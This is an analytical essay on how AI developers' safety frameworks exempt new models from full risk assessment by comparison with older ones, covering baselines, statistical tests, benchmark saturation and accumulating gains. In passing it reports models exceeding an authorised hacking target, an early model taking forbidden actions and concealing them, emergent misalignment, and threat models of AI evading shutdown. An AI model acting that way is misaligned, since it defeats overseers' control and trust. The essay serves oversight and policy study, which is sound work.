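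Safeguards can weaken in a similar way. OpenAI's clause should prevent this between two companies that follow it and measure safeguards accurately, because either company may weaken its safeguards only if they stay more protective than the other's. If one company's safeguards score 80 and the other's score 90, the second company can drop to 81, but the first can't then lower its own because its rival's are still stronger.

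The protection fails if each company underrates the other's safeguards. Suppose both rate their own at 80 but rate each other's 10 points lower than they really are. The first believes its rival is at 70, so it lowers its own safeguards to 71. The second then believes the first is at 61 and drops to 62. The first now believes its rival is at 52 and drops to 53. Each still believes it is the more careful company. This is why Mowshowitz wanted an outside party to make the comparison. Public acknowledgement would at least let others see these reductions, and OpenAI would also have to judge each time that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

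Accurate measurement doesn't help much if a third company releases a dangerous open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model would be stronger. Only the condition about overall risk would then keep OpenAI from lowering its own safeguards far.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information to make this possible. That would discourage a company from setting weaker standards than the others, but it wouldn't stop them all from lowering their standards together.

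### Baselines fixed to a date

A company can compare its model with the tools of a particular year, so that the baseline doesn't change when rivals release capable models. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI repeats this baseline in its Frontier Governance Framework.

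Suppose a novice with those tools has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure. Four companies then release models that raise the chance to 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%. Each model adds 3 percentage points to the chance before its release, but the last makes success seven times as likely as it was in 2021.

Anthropic uses a later date, but relies on it less than it used to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's previous policy compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline. In the current policy, 2023 appears only in a footnote, as an example of how to interpret the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model could let a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. In the footnote's example, "otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023 available,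 so any help those models already gave wouldn't count.

The choice of baseline date can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, because a later date excludes the gains that AI had already brought by then. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI would already have been very close to this threshold if it had chosen 2021 instead.

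An old baseline also becomes harder to test. To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers would ideally give one group the model and another only the tools available in 2021. But search engines now include AI answers, and participants may have learned from chatbots before the study began. Researchers might also credit the model with improvements unrelated to AI, such as better laboratory equipment that has made a procedure easier since 2021.

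The Frontier Model Forum objects to a fixed baseline mainly because it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker protections. OpenAI gets around this by combining a fixed baseline with a clause on rivals. Its 2021 baseline determines whether a model has High capability in biology, and the clause can then reduce the safeguards such a model needs. The fixed date therefore keeps the danger rating from drifting, but the level of protection can still fall.

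## Whether a small measured gain means a small gain in danger

Whichever model serves as the reference, a comparison exemption assumes that a small gain on the screening test means a small gain in danger. This assumption fails if the gain is concentrated in one dangerous field, if the model improves after the test, if it behaves differently without being more capable, or if the test can't detect the difference.

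### Large jumps in one field

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the two models on a general index and on tests of particular skills. The first five rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The others come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation.

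| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | general ability | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| ExploitBench | turning known flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | turning known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
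| FrontierCyber | attacks on real, current software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short challenges: network attacks | a single skill | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | a single skill | 51% | 52% |

A developer that exempted models gaining up to one point on the general index would have exempted Astra. Yet OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, after rating Sol only High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

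The near-tie was partly due to how the index was built. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs it, put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol on a revised version. The firm had dropped a science benchmark because the best models had nearly mastered it, and had added longer and more realistic tasks. The size of an overall gain therefore depends heavily on which tests are averaged.

OpenAI's own figures also call for some caution, because Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed several scores after first publishing them. But Irregular's results show the same pattern as OpenAI's, and the gains in hacking are too large for small corrections to matter.

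The best reply to this example is that nobody used the general index to judge whether Astra was dangerous. OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests, saw the jump in August and tightened its controls before release. A developer can avoid the problem by testing each dangerous field separately, as the European Code requires.

Even a single field can be too broad a category, though. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April because of its hacking skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding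 flaws, because the partners had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

The result can even depend on a few items within one test. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into full control of the program. According to *Firefox 147*, a web transcription of Anthropic's charts, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.4%. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4% (*Section 3* of the same transcription). The gain would therefore have looked small if the test had never included those two bugs.

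A small gain in a single skill can also compound over the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes 19% of attacks (0.95^32). At 98%, it completes 52%. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker, but the test results fit the pattern. Astra gained 6 points on short network attacks, where it had little room to improve, and 32 points on long scenarios.

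The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw something similar in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. But Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

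### Gains after the test

A screening test measures what a model can do with the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers chose. Users may later get the model to do much more.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers. To compare them, they estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training computation that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

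By this measure, one technique could take a model past the fourfold margin in Anthropic's old policy. But the estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and each technique helped with only some tasks. Multiplying the figures for several techniques would exaggerate their combined effect.

Newer results also show large gains from changing a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a task in which a model rewrites low-level code to make it run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, which is below the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved 427-fold, which is above the 40-hour mark and more than the stronger Mythos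 Preview achieved with the standard scaffold.

This result comes from one task, and Anthropic reports only the best speedup, which can vary a lot by luck. The older Opus 4.5 reached a 252-fold speedup on the same task with the standard scaffold, so the gain from changing the scaffold may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

More training can also change a model without changing its name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. Chance could explain the gap on the first attack, because with only ten attempts each, two checkpoints that both had a 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes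 in about a quarter of such comparisons. The successes on the second attack make a real improvement more likely, and AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do.

Developers can also build a specialist from a general model, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.5-Cyber from GPT-5.5 for verified security workers. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, rose only 3.8 points, from 81.8% to 85.6%. On ExploitGym, however, the specialist scored 39.5%, well above the 30.3% that OpenAI later reported for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test conditions may have differed. Anyone who checked only CyberGym would have seen what looked like a minor update.

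Better tools, such as a new scaffold, don't weaken the case for an exemption if they make the exempted model and the reference model equally more dangerous, because the exempted model still adds little to the existing danger. But AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its standard tests stop at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Its simulated network attacks allow 100 million, and scores were still rising at that limit. Two models that score about the same with 2.5 million tokens could therefore score very differently with 100 million.

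Testers could check for this by running both models at several budgets. If B's lead grows with the budget, a comparison at the lowest budget understates the risk. They could also retest A with current tools whenever they compare it with B, to see whether A has moved closer to the capability threshold. An expiry date, such as the six months in Anthropic's old policy, forces this kind of check.

### Changed behaviour at equal capability

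A model can also become more dangerous without any change in its scores on ability benchmarks, because it is more prone to do harm, ignores limits more often or hides what it is doing.

Fine-tuning can cause such changes by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task misbehaves on many unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how the training process, the original model and the data affect this. The misbehaviour was broad, but answers to some questions were much worse than answers to others. A tester who asks only a few questions, or only questions close to the new training data, could easily miss it.

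Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, to predict which answers would be more misaligned afterwards. If this works for commercial models, developers could focus their tests on the questions most likely to produce misaligned answers.

Astra and Sol show how much behaviour can change between consecutive models. OpenAI gave both a hacking test in which a model might be tempted to go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol did so 48.2% of the time and Astra 0.0%. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. OpenAI had worked for these large improvements, but a 0.3-point difference between two models on a general index would not reveal a 48-point change in behaviour, whether for better or worse. Astra was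 also worse in one respect, as its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

A score of 0.0% doesn't prove that a model never misbehaves. OpenAI wrote in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is about 1% for 300 trials.

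Some worrying behaviour is very rare. Anthropic found that, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. No quick screening test can do this, so monitoring during real use has to provide much of the evidence.

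For more common behaviour, a before-and-after comparison is practical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which researchers ask both versions the same questions. They also compare two samples from one unchanged model to see how much its answers normally vary. They then test whether any difference between the versions lies within limits they set in advance.

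Under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exemptions for updates, a fine-tuned version that was no more capable but more reckless could remain exempt. Anthropic's trigger for internal models and the European Code could both cover such a change, but only if somebody noticed it.

### What a statistical tie shows

Suppose A answers 60% of 200 test questions correctly and B answers 64%. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the standard error of the 4-point gain, its typical random error, is

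```
√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) = 0.0485, or 4.85 points
```

The 95% interval for the gain is 4 ± 1.96 × 4.85, or about −5.5 to +13.5 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The test can't rule out that B is slightly worse than A, or that it is much better, with a gain of 13 points.

Published rankings often separate models by gaps that could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant. The lack of significance is a good reason not to call the higher-ranked model better, but it doesn't show that the two are equal.

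If an exemption required only "no significant difference", a developer could improve its chance of getting one by asking fewer test questions. If B were truly 5 points better than A, a test with 200 questions per model would show no significant gain about 82% of the time, and a test with 50 would show none about 93% of the time.

### A test that puts the burden on the developer

A regulator could instead require a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't meaningfully worse than an old one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a version for comparing AI models. Researchers choose a margin in advance and assume that the new model is worse by at least that much. They reject this assumption only if the data are inconsistent with it.

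For dangerous abilities, the direction is reversed. The developer starts by assuming that B is better than A by at least the margin, and has to produce enough evidence to reject this. With a one-sided 5% test, B passes if

```
measured gain + 1.645 × standard error < margin
```

In the example, the left side is 4 + 1.645 × 4.85, or about 12 points. With a margin of 5 points, B would fail and need a full assessment. A model that really was 5 points better would pass only 5% of the time, however few questions the developer used.

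The cost falls on models that really are equal. If A and B both had a true score of 60%, B would pass with 200 questions per model only about 27% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need

```
(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 1,190 questions per model
```

This would be easy for multiple-choice questions, but very expensive if each task took a model several hours.

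Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because some questions are hard for both, and this shared difficulty then cancels out. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. For two equally good models, the number needed is

```
6.18 × share of questions on which they differ / margin²
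```

If the two models differ on 20% of the questions, a 5-point margin requires about 495 questions, less than half as many as before. In the 200-question example, suppose B solves 20 questions that A misses, and A solves 12 that B misses. The gain is still 4 points, but the 95% interval narrows to about −1.5 to +9.5 points. B would still fail the non-inferiority test, although by less.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of storing the same model with less precise numbers, tested on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but they differed on 17.66% of the questions. Researchers would have needed 2,730 questions to show that the two were equal within 2 points. Across 1,707 other comparisons from public records, the typical share of questions on which the result changed was about five times the typical change in the overall score. A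 new model can therefore match an old one's score and still do many tasks the old one couldn't, so a careful tester would look at which tasks those are.

Asking a model each question several times also helps detect small differences, since it may solve a question once and fail it the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation was usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question made it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

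These calculations may still be too optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported. If asking more questions could make up for this, each model would need roughly 3,300 to 7,400 questions instead of 1,190. But some of the error may come from the wording of the prompts or the scoring method, and more questions wouldn't remove that.

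A regulator would also have to fix the margin before the test, because a developer who saw the results first could choose a margin that its model meets. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared a cheaper system with Claude Opus 4.6 on 635 shared items. The results were enough to show that the two were equal within 7 points, but not within the 5 points chosen beforehand, so the paper didn't claim a match.

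A test with a wide margin can treat two scores as equal even when they really differ. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether 12 models did equally well on puzzles in English and Korean, counting differences of less than 10 points as equal. All 12 passed, although another test detected real differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A difference that size may be harmless for puzzles, but for a dangerous ability, whether it matters depends on what the extra successes let an attacker do, which no statistical test can determine.

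The European Code requires B to pass on every relevant benchmark, which makes it even harder for an equally capable model to qualify. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and such a model has an independent 80% chance of passing each. It passes all ten only 11% of the time. To raise this to about 80%, the developer needs a 98% chance on each benchmark. That takes about 2,630 questions per model per benchmark, or 1,090 if the models answer the same questions and differ on 20% of them. A developer whose harmless model fails has to do a full assessment, but it doesn't have to abandon the model.

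Large, cheap tests can show that two models are nearly equal at answering questions, but the tests closest to a real attack are usually much too small to rule out a small gain. If two models get different results on 20% of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, a developer can reliably rule out only gains of about 7 percentage points or more. If each model makes ten attempts at one simulated network attack and succeeds about half the time, the developer can rule out only gains of roughly 55 percentage points or more.

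### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if they are too easy. When two models both score near 100%, the benchmark is saturated and can't show how much better one of them is.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at first seemed equally good at hacking partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. Some comparisons also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Harder benchmarks and the later checkpoint then revealed a large gap.

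AISI had the same difficulty with its six longest cyber tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Yet on the 32-step network attack, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5.

A saturated benchmark makes even a non-inferiority test almost worthless. If model A scores 96%, model B can't beat it by 5 points, so B will always pass if the test has enough questions. The test also needs fewer questions near the ceiling, because scores vary less there. Two models that both score 98% would need only about 97 separate questions each, compared with 1,190 at 60%. A developer could therefore get an exemption most easily by using the least informative benchmark.

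The highest possible score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full attack in the default setup, so a model that scores 65% may already have reached the maximum.

A regulator could disqualify any benchmark on which the reference model already scores, say, 80% of the maximum. Developers would then need a steady supply of harder tests. Anthropic has stopped reporting some tests of AI research skills because they no longer distinguish recent models. The remaining tests were all too easy to show that Mythos Preview fell short of the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, and acknowledged that it was less confident in its judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

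Harder tests can have the opposite problem, because two models can look equal when both score zero. Neither Sol nor Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's most difficult challenges, which shows that both had limits but not how close either came to a solution. Giving credit for partial progress helps to show such differences. AISI counts the steps a model completes in a simulated attack, so it could see that Opus 4.6 got halfway through before any model had reached the end.

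## How small gains add up, and what limits them

Even if a screening test measures every gain correctly, a developer's models can improve enormously without a full assessment. How far they can go depends on the baseline. If the margin is a factor of k, and a developer makes n exempt releases in a row after a full assessment, then

```
rolling baseline:   total gain < k^n
fixed baseline:     total gain < k
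```

With a rolling baseline, each model can be almost k times as capable as the one before, so after n releases capability can grow by a factor of almost kⁿ. With a fixed baseline, every exempt model must stay within a factor of k of the same assessed model, however many releases there are. If capability is measured in points, gains add instead of multiplying, so the total gain is limited to n times the allowed margin with a rolling baseline and to a single margin with a fixed one.

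Suppose a developer releases a model every six weeks, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. Effective compute then grows about 34x a year, close to the 35x that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. The margin is fourfold, and model A has just had a full assessment.

| Release | Week | Effective compute relative to A | Rolling 4× rule | Fixed 4× rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5× | exempt | exempt |
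| 2 | 12 | 2.3× | exempt | exempt |
| 3 | 18 | 3.4× | exempt | exempt |
| 4 | 24 | 5.06× | exempt | full assessment |
| 5 | 30 | 7.6× | exempt | exempt |
| 6 | 36 | 11.4× | exempt | exempt |
| 7 | 42 | 17.1× | exempt | exempt |
| 8 | 48 | 25.6× | exempt | full assessment |

Under the rolling rule, the eighth model has 25.6 times the effective compute of the last model anyone fully assessed, although no single step came close to fourfold. The rule would also allow eight steps of almost fourfold each, which would multiply effective compute by about 65,000.

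The fixed rule requires a full assessment of the fourth release, which becomes the new baseline, and then of the eighth. If each full assessment takes four weeks, staff spend 8 of the 48 weeks on them, or 17% of their time. Assessing every release would take two thirds of their time. A fixed baseline therefore still saves most of the time that an exemption is meant to save.

A rolling baseline also gives a developer a reason to split a large improvement across several releases. A tenfold gain in one release would need a full assessment, but two releases of 3.2x each would not. Under a fixed baseline, the developer gains nothing by splitting the improvement.

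### Why "not notably more capable" doesn't carry over

Model C can be notably more capable than model A even if B is not notably more capable than A and C is not notably more capable than B. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce explained in 1956 how small differences can add up this way. In his example, a person likes coffee with one cube of sugar and dislikes it with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before, the drinker can't tell any cup from its neighbour but can easily tell the first from the last.

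Luce called the underlying structure a semiorder. Each item has a value, and people notice a difference between two items only if it is large enough. Applied to models with a margin of m points, where c is capability, two exemptions in a row establish that

```
c(B) < c(A) + m   and   c(C) < c(B) + m
so   c(C) < c(A) + 2m
```

If one model is not notably more capable than a second, and the second is not notably more capable than a third, the first may still be notably more capable than the third, because the two small differences can add up to twice the allowed margin. "Notably more capable than" does carry over across such comparisons, since two large gains make an even larger one.

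The margin can be set by a policy, or it can be the smallest gain a test can detect. As shown in the previous section, a test with 226 hacking challenges might reliably rule out only gains of about 7 points or more. Eight successive releases could each pass such a test against their predecessor and still add up to a gain of over 50 points. Testers would almost certainly detect a gain that large if they compared the last release directly with the original model.

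Comparisons with a third model can also reveal a difference that a direct comparison misses. If A scores 60 and B scores 68, they count as alike under a 10-point margin. But an older model that scores 55 is notably weaker than B and not notably weaker than A, which shows that B is stronger than A. Developers could learn more by testing each new model against several older ones.

### Rules that allow no gain

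Small gains can't add up on the measured scale if the margin is zero. If C is no more capable than B, and B is no more capable than A, then C is no more capable than A. This is why the rolling baseline in the early drafts of California's Senate Bill 1047 was less dangerous than it looked.

Random error can still let a better model qualify for the exemption. If each model answers 200 questions, as in the earlier example, a model that is really 3 points better will score lower about 27% of the time. Three such models in a row would all pass only about 2% of the time, so this is a small problem unless the developer can repeat a failed test.

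A chain of exempted models can also become more dangerous in ways that the benchmarks don't measure. A zero margin, which allows no gain in capability, would exclude many new models, since most companies release new models because they are better. That margin suits smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model.

### Which baseline each rule uses

| Rule | Baseline | What the text leaves open |
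|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | fixed | when the time limit starts |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | fixed until the next Risk Report | what counts as "significantly" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | rolling if each model gets a published analysis | how thorough that analysis must be |
| OpenAI, updates and derived models | unclear | whether an exempt model can be the "parent" of another |
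| Google DeepMind, later versions | unclear | which earlier version a "material" gain is measured from |
| Meta, updates | fixed for computation, unclear for capability | which version a "material" gain is measured from |
| European Code, similarly safe models | fixed, on the better reading | no explicit ban on using an exempt model as the reference |
| European Code, updates | fixed | how much weaker the safety case can get |
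| California bill, 2024 | rolling, with no gain allowed | which benchmarks are relevant |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | unclear | whether to compare with the last reported version or the last release |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' models | rolling, across companies | how much extra risk is "meaningful" |

OpenAI compares a derived model with its parent. If staff fine-tune A to make B, and then fine-tune B to make C, either A or B could count as C's parent. Comparing C with B is the looser reading, because it ignores any gain from A to B. That does limited damage while the models are far below the High threshold, because OpenAI must still test any model with a plausible chance of reaching it. But staff would have to notice that the chance had become plausible.

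Google DeepMind's rule refers to later versions of a model the company has already assessed, which suggests measuring gains from a fixed baseline. But the wording doesn't rule out measuring each gain from the latest release. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could both make the baseline clear by adding "since the last full assessment" to their rules.

Anthropic's current rule is harder to classify because its baseline moves only when the company publishes a risk analysis. At the pace of the worked example, five releases could add up to a 7.6-fold gain in the seven months that might pass before a Risk Report covers a model.

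### When an exemption is safe

A fixed baseline limits the gain between full assessments but doesn't guarantee that the gain is safe. If a developer's safeguards are adequate only below a capability threshold, the exemption is safe only if

```
assessed capability + margin + later enhancements + measurement error
    < capability threshold
```

Later enhancements are capability gains from post-training done after the assessment. Measurement error must include errors in both the assessment of the reference model and the comparison with the new one. With a rolling baseline, where each exempt model becomes the reference for the next, the margin is added once for each exempt release.

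Suppose the threshold is 100, later enhancements could add 8 points, and the tests could understate capability by 12 points. Exempt models then have to score below 80.

| Assessed capability of the reference model | Room left below 80 | Is a 10-point margin safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | yes |
| 65 | 15 | yes |
| 70 | 10 | no |
| 75 | 5 | no |
| 80 | 0 | no |

If the reference model is at 70, a model just inside the margin could reach the threshold by using both allowances in full, although the same margin was safe at 60. If the reference model is at 80, it could cross the threshold itself, even if the developer released nothing new. With a rolling baseline, the problem starts at 60, because two exempt releases could use up all 20 points.

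The quantities are multiplied rather than added when they are expressed as multiples of effective compute. The earlier figure of 6.9x for Anthropic's 2024 limits covered only the margin and later enhancements. If the tests could also have underestimated the reference model by a factor of 1.5, Anthropic would have needed a buffer of more than 10x.

How far ahead developers need to look for enhancements depends on how they release the model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left some margin in case someone modified a model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it and improved it in the following months, but acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. An open-weight model needs the largest margin, because its developer can't withdraw it when users find a technique that makes it more dangerous.

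This condition also works only if there is a threshold the models haven't yet crossed. OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, so there is no higher threshold for staff to check its successors against. Instead, they have to judge how much more capable a model could become before Astra's safeguards no longer contain it, which is harder to express as a score.

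### Remedies and their costs

The table applies five remedies to the same series of releases. The second and fifth keep the rolling 4x rule but add a 26-week limit.

| Remedy | Largest gain without a new full assessment | Full assessments in 48 weeks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4× baseline | 3.4× | 2 | keeping old models and tests usable |
| Expiry after 26 weeks | 5.1× | 1 | some unnecessary assessments |
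| Cumulative 4× allowance | 3.4× | 2 | detailed records, and errors that add up |
| Margin that shrinks near the threshold | depends on the distance | depends on the distance | frequent assessments near the threshold |
| Assessment that looks 26 weeks ahead | 5.1×, if the forecast covers it | 1 | reliance on a forecast |

A fixed baseline is the simplest remedy. The main difficulty is that the reference model ages. Its benchmarks may become saturated, and its recorded scores may come from outdated tools. Staff then have to run both models on new tests, so they must keep the old model available. This takes few resources compared with a full assessment.

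An expiry date covers gains that the screening test misses, including those from new tools for old models, but it doesn't limit how much capability can grow before that date. If progress in the worked example were twice as fast, so that each release had 2.25 times the effective compute of the last, the rolling rule would let through a 25.6-fold gain within six months. A fixed 4x baseline would catch the second release. Combining an expiry date with a fixed baseline, as Anthropic did until February 2026, therefore works better than either alone.

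Progress may have sped up this much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-month exemption allows about as much progress as a year-long one did before. Across the full range, it allows about 8 to 18 months of progress at the earlier pace. Outsiders can't easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

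**A cumulative allowance** caps the total gain after a full assessment at, say, fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, each 1.5x release uses 29% of the allowance, so it covers three such releases but not a fourth. Some regulators outside AI already add up small changes in a similar way.

If the measurements are all accurate, the allowance gives the same result as a fixed baseline. It is more useful when developers can't compare a new model directly with the original, perhaps because they have since replaced the tests. It can also include changes that a capability score leaves out, such as giving a model access to more of a company's systems.

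Staff could record every minor gain as zero and never use up the allowance. A stricter rule would deduct the largest gain that each release's test couldn't rule out. If that is 7 points each time and the allowance is 20, the third release needs a full assessment even if none of the three is better than the original. Developers would have a good reason to run larger tests, since a more precise result would use up less of the allowance. But the deductions would usually add up to more than the true total gain, because the errors in separate tests partly cancel out.

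**A shrinking margin** directly addresses the safety condition. A developer could set the margin at half the gap between the baseline model and the level exempt models must stay below. In the example above, that level is 80, so a model at 60 would get a margin of 10 points. If the next model reached 70, the margin would fall to 5, and if the one after that reached 75, it would fall to 2.5. Even with a rolling baseline, the chain would never reach 80.

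This depends on knowing how far each model is from the threshold, which Anthropic found it couldn't predict with confidence. The margin also soon becomes smaller than the tests can detect, and from then on every release needs a full assessment. Full assessments are easier to justify near the threshold than far below it, because that is where a mistake would matter most. But requiring them gives the company a reason to argue that the threshold is further away.

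### Assessments that look ahead

An assessor can also try to clear a range of future models in advance. METR did this for OpenAI in 2025, using a measure it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

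In August 2025, METR concluded that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to produce two kinds of dangerous AI. One would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other could acquire resources, keep itself running without humans and avoid shutdown. METR counted development as incremental if the gain was no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, and if nothing about the model's architecture, tools or access changed in a way that meaningfully affected risk.

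This amounted to a comparison exemption with a fixed baseline and a margin equal to one earlier generation's progress. But METR noticed that the definition was circular, because people would have to measure a new model's capability to know whether the conclusion covered it. In its next assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, METR covered six months of further development instead. It worked in three steps:

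1. **Check the trend.** METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with past progress.
2. **Project it forward.** METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that most reasonable variations would stay below 20 hours.
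3. **Compare it with the dangers.** A model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Models had also tended to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR therefore judged that neither danger was likely within the six months.

To test how sensitive the first step was to its methods, METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

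The conclusion held only if there was no break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. For example, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR (2025) had written after the GPT-5 assessment that such answers increased its confidence, but that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take a lot of work.

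METR also did not assess the model's alignment or its usefulness for biological weapons and other misuse, so a developer could not have used the conclusion to exempt later models from biology tests. A similar forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered Astra's jump in hacking ability unless the forecast had also addressed cyberattacks.

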